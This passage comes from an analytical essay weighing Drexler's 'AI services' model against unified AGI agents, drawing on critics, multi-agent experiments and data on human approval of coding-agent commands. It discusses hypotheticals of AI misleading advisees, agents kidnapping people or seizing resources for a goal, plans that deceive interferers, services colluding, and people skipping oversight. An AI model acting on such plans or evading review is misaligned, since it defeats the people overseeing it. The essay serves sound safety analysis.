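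Drexler found a similar division of labour inside a 2017 translation model that contained thousands of small "expert" networks. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them, and the experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them subjects. He treats this as evidence that specialisation is natural. It also shows that one trained system can contain all the specialists, so the distinction between a broad system and a collection of services depends partly on where one draws the boundary.

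Matching tasks to services works best once somebody has defined the task. Finding a translator for a manual is easy, but a failing company may not know whether it needs a cheaper product or a different one. In the AI services view, people make that decision with advice from planning services.

### Designing a drug

Drexler outlines a series of services for engineering design, and separately discusses how AI could automate biomedical research without a single agent in charge. If a company combined the two to develop a migraine drug, the work might look like this:

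| Service | Result | Limits | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A written brief | Stops when the company accepts the brief | Which patients to help and which side effects to tolerate |
| Specification | Targets for potency, toxicity and cost | Sees only the brief and published research | Whether the targets match what they meant |
| Molecule design | Twenty scored candidates | Two days of computing, no laboratory access | Nothing at this step |
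| Criticism | Likely ways each candidate could fail | Cannot change the designs | Which three candidates to make |
| Laboratory testing | Measurements from cells and animals | One laboratory, approved procedures, a fixed budget | Whether each animal study, and later a human trial, may begin |
| Trial monitoring | Weekly safety reports | Cannot change doses or recruit patients | Whether the trial continues |

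Suppose the criticism service reports that no existing service can predict whether this family of molecules damages the liver. The company asks the development service to build a predictor. The development service collects old test results, trains the predictor and passes it to a separate testing service, which tries it on molecules that were not in the training data. Once people approve the predictor, the design service can use it for every later project. The collection has gained a new ability without anyone retraining the older services.

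The people in the last column rely on AI advice, so it matters how developers train the adviser. Suppose a candidate drug is worth 10 points if the company goes ahead with it, and an honest description gives it a 50% chance of approval. If developers score the adviser on what actually happens, its expected score is:

chance of approval × value if approved = 0.5 × 10 = 5

Playing down a side effect might raise the chance of approval to 90% and the adviser's score to 9. Drexler proposes scoring the adviser only on the proposal's value if approved. The adviser then scores 10 whether or not it plays down the side effect, so it gains nothing by misleading anyone. Drexler warns that companies competing for customers may still prefer advisers that tell people what they want to hear.

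He expects AI to take over decisions that need split-second reactions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Senior people have more time for strategic decisions, and he sees little reason for them to hand these over to AI, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

Drexler quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares to show what this arrangement avoids. An agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments if its instructions didn't rule that out. None of the services in the table has curing cancer as its goal, so none would benefit from a kidnapping. The company does have that goal, so it could still misuse the services.

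The company might not see any of these divisions. Drexler allows for another service that coordinates the rest and lets users reach them through one conversation, so the collection could look like a single assistant.

### Forecast or recommendation?

According to Drexler, developers build AI for particular tasks, increasingly use AI to help, and could continue this way until their services surpass people at everything. He recommends that they keep to this approach, because separate parts with competing roles are easier to test and control. He considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches current practice, since developers are more likely to adopt safety measures that suit what they already do.

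The description and the recommendation need separate evidence. A company building an agent with open-ended goals would count against the description but not the recommendation. Proof that services are safer would not show that companies will choose them. Drexler's wording sometimes covers both claims, as when he writes that people "will (or readily could)" have comprehensive services before AGI agents, where only "will" is a forecast.

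He also thought that people would probably build AGI agents eventually "unless actively prevented". He expected comprehensive services to arrive first and unified agents to come later as one of their products.

### Intelligence as a resource

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's more recent restatement, summarises 27 articles he wrote over two years. Anthropic's Claude drafted the summary and Drexler edited it. In it he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". On this view, an organisation could assign more AI to a job just as it now assigns more staff or computing power.

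Drexler models large AI projects on human institutions. Several AI systems would propose competing plans and criticise one another's. People would choose among the plans, and specialised systems would carry out the parts, each with a defined budget and authority. Other systems would monitor the results so that people could revise the plan. He points out that people have sent spacecraft to the Moon in this way, although no single person understood the whole project.

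He thinks recent AI development supports his view. He writes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organise "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". His evidence is a February 2024 post from Berkeley AI Research, which predates most of today's agents and observed that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components.

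He is largely right about structure, since Andon's businesses, *MiniCorp* and the million-step puzzle solver all divide the work among many parts.

The evidence about goals is much more mixed, because the number of components doesn't determine whether any of them keeps one. The puzzle solver had far more parts than Andon's businesses, but only Andon's lead agents keep a long-term goal. The single agents in *CEO-Bench* also had one. These demonstrations and tests show that people will build such agents, but not how common they are. A programmer who asks an agent to fix one bug and then reviews the change is using something much closer to a service.

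Where the goal is kept between tasks is therefore better evidence of whether a system is a single agent or a collection of services than the number of parts it has. In the institutions Drexler describes, people hold the plan and can drop it at any time. Andon's staff could also overrule Luna, but Luna pursued the goal of making the shop profitable from day to day.

Drexler also writes that his work "is not an exercise in prediction", which makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

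### What counts as a service?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo worried that Drexler had replaced one vague term, "AGI", with another, "service". The word has a fairly clear meaning for today's technology, but may not for much more powerful systems. An image classifier is obviously a service. A system that draws up a ten-year strategy for a government could also be one if it delivers the strategy on time and within its budget, even though it might need nearly every ability that people associate with a unified agent.

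Careful readers of Drexler have disagreed about such cases. When Wei Dai asked about an AI that makes a plan to cure cancer, Shah counted the plan-maker as a service. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler would consider curing cancer too broad a goal to be safe and would want people to break it into narrower tasks first. After rereading Drexler's report, McCluskey decided that Drexler did allow planning services with dangerously broad goals, but probably expected senior decision-makers to restrict access to them.

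Drexler doesn't claim that the boundary between services and agents is sharp. In his London talk, he said that many services, including self-driving cars, are agents, and that even military planning could be a service if the system worked within bounded time and resources.

Those bounds do not exclude much. *CEO-Bench* limited each agent's time and starting cash. Only the result was open-ended, because more money was always better. A target of exactly $2 million would have bounded the result too, but reaching it might have taken almost the same planning, negotiation and memory.

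McCluskey suggested looking at which parts of the world a system's objective covers. A trained image classifier has an objective only about its own output, while an agent trying to keep a company profitable has one about customers, competitors and next year's sales. This criterion separates the two cases better than a time limit does, but it is harder to check because developers can't yet reliably tell what objective a system learned, even though they know what they trained it to do.

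## Does one broad system outperform many specialised ones?

Companies would prefer a single broad system to a set of specialised AI services if it gave better results for the money, even if the services could together do every task. A system can be broad in its training, when developers teach one model many skills, or in its work, when one agent does a whole job without dividing it up. A company could have the first without the second by dividing a job among a hundred copies of the same broadly trained model, so evidence about how to train AI isn't enough to decide how to organise its work.

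### The case for breadth

Engineers can take a structured approach to building a self-driving car, with separate components that find the objects in the camera image, predict how they will move, and choose a path. They can also train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering, which is called end-to-end training. In his summary of Drexler, Shah argued that deep learning had shown end-to-end training to be better than a structured approach wherever it is possible. It had already proved better in computer vision and language processing, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. He agreed that specialised AI services would come first, because structured approaches tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single system to outperform those services at most tasks once somebody could build one.

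One likely reason is the information lost between stages. If the first component passes on only a list of objects, the later ones can't take into account that a pedestrian was looking at a phone. A network trained end to end can pass on whatever information helps. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that people don't understand good internal representations well enough to design them, so learned ones usually work better. He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does, not to modules themselves. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

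Ngo also doubted that most complex tasks can be split cleanly between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on much of what he already knew, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them.

Even when work can be divided into separate tasks, people use mostly the same faculties for all of them. A lawyer and an engineer both read, remember, and work out what a client wants. Ngo argued that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build one system that has them. A system that could also pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still, because developers would not have to retrain it for each one.

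These arguments look stronger now than they did in 2019. The same base model can write essays, translate text and fix software, and it can often do an unfamiliar task from a written instruction. Ngo did agree with Drexler about the early stages. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a superhuman unified system, perhaps because a model could learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as lawyers do. For later stages, he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, and weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

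### Natural lumps

In the comments on his summary, Shah recalled that Drexler wrote a response to the end-to-end objection because so many early readers raised it. Shah pointed to chapters 12 and 13 of the 2019 report. On his account, Drexler thinks a unified agent would solve problems differently from the services and be more complex, but would not be much more capable. There would then be little demand for unified agents, since services could do the same work as well or better.

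Wei Dai found this hard to reconcile with a later chapter on defending the world against such agents. If the agents were barely more capable than services, Dai argued, the policing and defence that already worked against people using services would also work against the agents. Drexler also wrote that unified agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs. Dai asked why those should come later than whatever breakthroughs the services need. Shah shared Drexler's intuition, partly because training methods at the time produced systems that optimise over a limited period, but he agreed that the arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

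Robin Hanson defended Drexler on different grounds. He had argued against Yudkowsky that innovation rarely comes in large lumps. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he points out that Drexler's argument is about lumps of tasks, meaning sets of tasks that are much less efficient to do separately. Tasks could be lumpy even if innovation came in small steps, provided that thousands of small improvements all went into one system.

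Hanson compares the critics' view with Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that these monopolists would merge into a few giant firms. Most scholars now reject that prediction, he writes, because being big has drawbacks as well as benefits. Economists study this trade-off as a "make or buy" choice, such as whether a carmaker should make its own seats or order them from a supplier. Making them in-house is better when the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thinks AI researchers ignore this history, and also how people have underestimated the difficulty of building large software systems without much structure.

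Ngo's essay meets both conditions for making something in-house. Each paragraph depended on his overall view of the subject, and he could not have written a specification for "understand this idea" that another service could fulfil. So Hanson and Ngo could accept the same rule and still disagree about how much valuable work resembles the essay rather than the car seat.

The comparison with firms is also imperfect because human expertise can't be copied. A person who spends years becoming a cardiologist has little time left to become a tax lawyer, so a growing firm has to hire people who know different things. Developers can copy a trained AI model, which removes one of the main reasons people specialise. The copies still need to coordinate, because each must learn from messages or shared files what the others have done.

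### The cost of a hundred small models

Drexler gave a new argument for specialists, based on the cost of training, in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). The computing needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. For the best results, developers increase both in proportion, so:

training cost ∝ parameters × text ∝ parameters²

A model with 500 billion parameters costs a hundred times as much to train as one with 50 billion, because it has ten times as many parameters and learns from ten times as much text. For the same money, a developer could train a hundred of the smaller models, which together would have ten times as many parameters for storing knowledge as the large one. Drexler adds that smaller models do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar once they are in use.

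| Models for the same training cost | Parameters in each | Parameters in total | Training text in total (large model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 billion | 500 billion | 1 |
| 100 | 50 billion | 5 trillion | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 50 trillion | 100 |

The last column follows from the same rule, but Drexler leaves it out of his argument. Each of the hundred models needs a tenth as much text as the large one, so together they need ten times as much. If they are all trained on the same general text, they mostly learn the same things. Training each model only on its own subject would require finding that much good writing on cardiology and on each of the 99 other subjects.

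Specialists also duplicate shared knowledge. A cardiology model and a tax model both need grammar, arithmetic and common sense. If these basics take up 90% of each 50-billion-parameter model, each of the hundred models has 5 billion parameters left for its own subject. Counting the basics only once, the models together hold 545 billion parameters of distinct knowledge (500 billion specialised and 45 billion shared), hardly more than the single large model. If the basics take up only half of each model, the specialists still hold about five times as much distinct knowledge as the large model. Drexler's conclusion depends heavily on this share, which he doesn't estimate.

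He concedes that specialisation has other difficulties. Someone has to decide where it makes sense, collect the data and judge the results, and the people able to do this are in hospitals and universities, not AI companies. A system of specialised models must also choose the right one for each task and keep track of the context as work passes between them. He accepts that these difficulties have held specialised models back, and that training models on everything at once has proved "unexpectedly powerful". He expects the difficulties to lessen as AI helps experts build models and takes over the coordination.

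Experts can avoid some of the costs by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model a little further on their subject. A cardiologist who does this gets a specialised model that has already learned grammar and arithmetic. But only the last stage of its training is specialised, and someone must first pay to train the broad model.

Drexler now also gives large general models a lasting place. He expects them to understand requests, keep track of context and direct smaller models, which would make generality one more specialised role. His main example is Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain AI models of their own, but Biomni looks more like one broad model using many tools than a group of specialised models. He bases his claim that the industry is rapidly adopting such designs on an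 AI-written summary that he had not checked, and he asks readers not to cite its details as facts.

### Newer arguments for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a system with limited resources should perform better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it tries to cover them all. They start from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method works best on every possible problem. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at each, an effect known as negative transfer. Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which was designed to predict the shapes of proteins and far surpassed earlier methods. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match AlphaFold at this task.

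The theorem supports specialisation less than it seems to, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, and that a single system could match specialists by developing specialised parts inside itself. AlphaFold suggests that specialists do better when a task has its own kind of data and little connection to ordinary language. It is weaker evidence about law, accountancy or management, which have much more in common with one another.

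Their reply to Shah's kind of argument is more persuasive. They accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. But they argue that future developers may need to know less biology to build a protein model and still gain by training it only on proteins. However, the goal they propose for AI is the ability to learn new tasks quickly, which is one of the abilities that Ngo thought would favour a single system.

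In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a way to use the thousands of models that already exist. "Judge" models would rate the others on qualities such as factual accuracy and legal knowledge, and a "router" would use the ratings to send each request to a suitable model. Easy requests would go to cheap models. Developers could also repair a specialist without the decline in other subjects that often follows when they adjust a general model. Several of the researchers work at Martian, a company that develops such routers. The team acknowledges that most people prefer the convenience of one model for everything, so excellent specialists can struggle to find users.

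A mathematical argument comes from Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They compare how quickly errors fall as the number of training examples, N, increases:

single model: error ≈ N^(−1/D)

specialists: error ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

D is the number of dimensions needed to describe every possible input, K is the number of tasks, and d is the number of dimensions needed for the hardest single task. Suppose D is 20 and d is 2. Halving the error then takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much data for the single model and 2^2 (four) times as much for the specialists.

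This large advantage comes from assuming that the tasks occupy cleanly separated regions, each much simpler than the whole space, and that a router sends nearly every input to the right specialist. The single model gets no information about this structure, so it has to learn the entire 20-dimensional space. A single network that learned to tell the tasks apart would also get the faster rate. Liao and colleagues treat models with built-in expert networks, like the 2017 translation model that Drexler cited, as a case of the routing they analyse. The theorem therefore supports specialisation, but not necessarily separate models.

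Adding more specialists also makes routing harder. Liao and colleagues find that when the router is a neural network, the upper limit on its error rate grows with the square root of K, the number of specialists, so the best number is between very few and very many. They extend the result to networks of agents that pass work to one another, provided the network is designed well enough to keep errors from growing. They attribute the failures of real agent teams to poor design. That may often be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any failure could count as poor design.

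### One agent against a team

Researchers have tested the division of work more directly than the division of skills. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised teams had a lead agent, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let members talk to one another. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, team and test, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

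| Kind of task | Success of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the best team raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%. Across all tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

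Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another studies company filings and a third works out the effect on operations, and a lead agent combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in order ran out of steps before it had covered them. In Minecraft, one agent could craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and making the item. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it spent much of its budget on messages that the task hardly needed.

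Kim and colleagues also found that using a team of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because single agents exceeded it on office work and teams still did slightly better, while on command-line tasks single agents fell well below it and teams gained almost nothing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the tests used only 20 tasks for each combination. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's jobs, and teams will help with harder ones instead.

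Later work has been less favourable to teams. A team of five agents makes at least five attempts at a problem, so comparing it with one attempt by one agent unfairly favours the team. With this in mind, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that got repeated attempts or a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single direct answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of these they no longer won once the single model could answer several times and take a vote.

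In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A vote among five agents was right 74.7% of the time, but after the same agents debated, accuracy fell to 71.5%. All of the gain over a single answer came from having five answers, and debating reduced it.

A simple model explains how discussion can make a group worse. Suppose that in each round an agent with the wrong answer corrects it with probability a, and an agent with the right answer abandons it with probability b. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the share of agents who start out right is above:

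a / (a + b)

Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of a group's wrong answers (a) and makes 10% of its right answers wrong (b). Discussion then raises accuracy if the group starts below 75% and lowers it if the group starts above 75%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 60% after one round, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%. Strong models are more likely to start above the threshold, which fits the finding that teams help less as single agents improve.

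Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that discussion between agents can't add information if they all have the same evidence. Discussion could in principle help when each agent has different evidence, but only if they can share it properly. In an experiment with one openly available model, agents that had to combine separate clues did worse than random guessing among four answers.

Messages between agents can also lose information that a single agent would have kept. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts. When a single agent and a team were allowed the same amount of reasoning, the single agent did at least as well. This supports Ngo's doubts about tasks that don't split into separate parts.

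Larger teams have more to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in app-building tasks, each agent used the least text in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other like tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Drexler's services use the more efficient, tool-like arrangement.

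Most of these experiments measure which arrangement gets more right answers from the same budget, but a company may care more about finishing sooner. A hundred agents that together use twice as much computing as one might still be worth it if they finish in a day instead of a month. The experiments also don't compare specialists with generalists, because the members of a team were usually copies of the same general model.

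### A thousand copies of one model

Teams of copies of an AI model are now an ordinary product. In February 2026, *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) described a feature of Anthropic's coding tool that lets a lead agent assign parts of a project to teammates working in parallel. Anthropic has since tried the same arrangement on a much larger scale to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

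Anthropic first completed this task in September 2026, with dozens of agents working for 11 days under one researcher. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of mathematics, which recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which were ready to work on. The result completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems for computers to check, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been working on a more modern proof of the same theorem.

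In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 copies of an early version of that model, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One copy was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was told to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were told to expect work from the lead and ask about anything unclear. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and submitted their proofs to a shared collection of files, where a grader checked them.

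The team finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as much output text as the September team and producing a proof a seventh as long. If every copy had worked throughout, this would amount to more than three years of work for one agent. The second team had a head start, with 47 results already proved in the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. It also used a newer model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number of agents alone. Mathematics of this kind suits a team unusually well, because a computer can check each piece separately and reject a wrong one before other agents build on it.

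The run fits what Shah and Ngo expected about training. No helper specialised in one branch of mathematics, and instructions rather than separate training gave them their different jobs. General tools and a better model also replaced a platform people had designed for the purpose, much as end-to-end training had replaced hand-built stages. Ngo had worried that people would have to specify how a task divides. Here people supplied the milestones, but an AI divided the rest of the work.

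Drexler was closer to right about how the work would be organised. Agents completed bounded pieces, passed them on in a form that others could check, and together finished far sooner than one agent would have. But he expected large models to coordinate smaller specialists, whereas the helpers in this team had capabilities as broad as the lead's.

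## Could a general agent be assembled quickly from existing services?

If Anthropic could turn a thousand copies of one model into a team with a single goal, someone might just as easily combine superhuman AI services into a unified agent. Drexler's plan for living with dangerous agents depends on this not happening too soon.

### Time to build defences

In chapter 32 of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that people could coexist with superintelligent agents that don't share their values. He expects services to reach superhuman ability before such agents exist. People could then use the services to build defences before any hostile agent could interfere. He calls this stage "unopposed preparation".

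AI services would first play attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers, to learn what it takes to block every attack with a wide margin. People would then install security systems based on the results, watch for dangerous physical capabilities, and step in when a threat appeared. An agent that arrived later might be brilliant at hacking but would gain little power from it if important computers already ran software mathematically proven secure. Bostrom used "superpower" to mean an ability that far exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Drexler argues that no agent could gain one in a well-prepared world.

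The plan works only if services arrive well before agents. Drexler argues that they can, but he also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents.

### A plan maker and a plan executor

In a 2019 discussion with Rohin Shah, Wei Dai questioned whether there would be a gap between superhuman services and agents. Dai asked what would stop people from connecting some services into an agent, or hiring services to design one, as soon as they could. If they did, agents would arrive at almost the same time as superhuman services, leaving no time to prepare.

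Shah first answered with Drexler's view that there would be little demand for such an agent. Dai replied that some people would want to use one to take over the world before defences were ready. Low demand would therefore keep people from building an agent in that period only if agents were barely more capable than services, and Shah expected them to be better.

Shah then argued that such an agent would be hard to build. Services are bounded, so connecting them would not obviously produce anything with a long-term aim. He imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor that reads the plan and carries out the next step. Together they would be generally intelligent, but each would stop after its short task. He concluded that the pair would have no instrumental goals, such as gaining resources.

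Dai's counterexample was a plan to cure cancer. A plan maker that thinks for only an hour can still write a plan that covers decades, and the plan could include deceiving people who might interfere, or even causing human extinction. Shah withdrew his claim and said that the instrumental goals would be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it. He thought this made the problem easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. He later pointed out that people could look at the plan, or check it against a model of what humans approve of.

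Dai had already anticipated inspection, and expected that somebody in a hurry would remove it and have the plan maker write directly for the executor. Shah thought inspection might become standard practice if it was easy enough, and that people might gain little by leaving it out.

How much speed they would gain by skipping inspection depends on how long it takes. If the plan maker and the executor each take an hour per plan, they complete 12 plans a day without inspection. Having a person spend eight hours checking each plan would cut that to 2.4 a day, while a six-minute check would cut it by only about 5%.

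Dai then read the chapters Shah had recommended and found that most argued only that agents would not come before services. One chapter argued that combining every ability in a single self-modifying agent adds complexity. Dai asked why anyone would need to do that when they could connect a plan maker to an executor and then to the internet. Shah replied that Drexler probably wouldn't call the result an AGI agent. He took Drexler's term to mean a system trained as a whole to pursue one long-term goal, with no readable plan for people to check. The goal of Dai's system would depend on what someone asked the plan maker to do.

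The exchange ended with Shah agreeing that the timing was an important crux and that Drexler had not settled it. The difference in definitions does not restore the time to prepare, because if somebody asked Dai's system to gain power over ten years, the defences would have to stop it whatever people called it. Shah's better point is that an assembled agent may have a readable plan, which helps if people read it.

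### Do people inspect what agents do?

Coding agents are a small-scale test, because they often propose a plan and then ask permission for individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to act. This supports Shah's hope that people will look at plans. But 25% of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

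Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers and show each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for most individual and team subscribers, in place of human approval.

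Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but other research also finds weak oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Dai's worry about people in a hurry also has some support. Among business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive users may have been the first to adopt it. All these people wanted working software, while somebody racing to build a powerful agent before anyone could stop it would have a much stronger reason to skip the plan review too.

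### Soares's dilemma

Dai assumed that services could be good enough to assemble into an agent. In July 2022 Soares, the AI safety researcher whose cancer example Drexler had quoted, questioned whether services could be both useful and safe. He addressed an "Imaginary Eric" and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler himself. He argued that either the separate services lack "the heart of intelligence" and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough of it to pose the whole problem of controlling a general agent. He also expected systems that aren't divided into services to improve so fast that they would end the world before people using services could save it.

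The dilemma assumes that the essential part of intelligence must be inside one component, much as Byrnes expects a single learning method to produce general AI. If it can instead come from how the components work together, a group could be powerful even if none of its components is dangerous.

Soares's second possibility has partly come true, since many services now run on base models with broad abilities. But having those abilities is different from using them to pursue a long-term goal.

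Drexler accepts that services may be extremely capable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that they would have to collude to pursue a hidden goal, and that their opposing roles would make collusion unlikely. But this safeguard depends on the organisation being careful, and a careless one could still give the most capable service an open-ended goal.

### Sixteen days after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a company in Edinburgh according to Fortune (2023), published the code for a program called Auto-GPT. A similar project, BabyAGI, followed on 2 April, according to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*. Auto-GPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

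Auto-GPT, released 16 days after GPT-4, gave the model internet access and a memory, and called it repeatedly in a loop. According to VentureBeat, a user only had to supply a goal, such as preparing a podcast. The design was very close to the combination of plan maker, executor and internet connection that Dai had described four years earlier.

Much of the groundwork for a general agent already existed. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) included ReAct, a Google method that has a model alternate between reasoning and acting, and Toolformer, Meta's method for teaching a model to use tools. OpenAI was also adding plugins that connected its models to other companies' services.

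People could assemble an agent quickly, but making it reliable took longer. Running a model in a loop lets it act repeatedly but doesn't make each step more reliable, so small mistakes could still ruin long tasks. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, with making later agents possible. Its examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3, came out between one and two years after Auto-GPT.

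This delay fits Shah's intuition that long-term planning would not emerge automatically with the other abilities. But it is weak evidence that there will be a period of preparation in the future, because developers now train models to plan and use tools before releasing them. Anyone assembling an agent today starts with a model that can already do much of the planning and tool use. In January 2026, OpenClaw, an agent made by a single developer, was downloaded tens of thousands of times within days (Exponential View, 2026).

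Agents may also already be capable of more than users let them do. The Decoder describes Anthropic's idea of a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It also reports that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience. If so, agents could take on much more work in a short time without any new model.

### Drexler's reassessment

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the first of these agents had appeared. He thought its abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

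He made two concessions that bear on Dai's question. He concluded from language models that general agents "may be more directly accessible than previously thought", and he still thought people would probably build them. He also accepted that his argument that unified agents would be too complex was "significantly (but not decisively)" weaker, because language models were an example of how one system could have many abilities. He added that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could readily act out the worst behaviour that writers on AI risk had imagined.

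But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable than equally capable groups of task-focused systems, and he thought the unified agents would be riskier and harder to develop. General models could be adapted to narrow roles, so in his view their breadth made specialisation easier. He expected the most versatile services to eventually act like general agents that serve their users, while remaining easier to monitor and correct. He thought the main threat would come from people misusing AI.

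One reader objected that an agent told to make as much money as possible, with little supervision, would be enormously valuable to its owner. The reader argued that services might do everything the productive economy needs without meeting all the needs of an individual who wants more money. Andon's shops are a modest version of this, and the demand for them doesn't depend on unified agents being better at any particular task.

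Drexler left chapters 26 to 37 out of his reassessment as too broad or outside its focus, so he did not revisit the period of preparation. His later *Framework* relies less on that period being long. Analysts could prepare defensive plans while governments continued to compete, and leaders could adopt the plans once the danger was obvious. AI would then help build the defences quickly. This shortens the time needed after superhuman services arrive, but the defences must still be working before agents become dangerous.

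Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, praised Drexler for foreseeing, in broad terms, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one independent agent.

### A patchwork that nobody designs

People set out to build Auto-GPT and OpenClaw as agents, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general AI could appear without anyone setting out to build it. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, agents that individually fall short of general AI would reach it together by delegating tasks to one another.

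The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make a basic mistake on an easier one. Agents also differ in their tools and the software around them. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents that together produce a financial report, though none has all the skills the report requires.

The benefit depends on how different the agents are. Suppose each agent can do 30% of all kinds of cognitive task. If their skills are unrelated, the share that ten agents can cover between them is:

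1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

If all ten are copies of one model with the same tools, they still cover only 30%. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents may be copies of a single base model and see this as an advantage, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also have fewer different skills to combine, so they may gain less from cooperating than agents built on different models would.

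Agents from different companies also need a common way to find each other and exchange work. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), originally from Google, lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results. With such protocols, an agent could have another agent do work it can't do itself, even if its developers hadn't planned for it. It could even hire people for narrow jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a system that includes people a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

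### What would make it sudden?

An agent has reason to delegate a task when:

another agent's price + cost of handing over < cost of doing it alone

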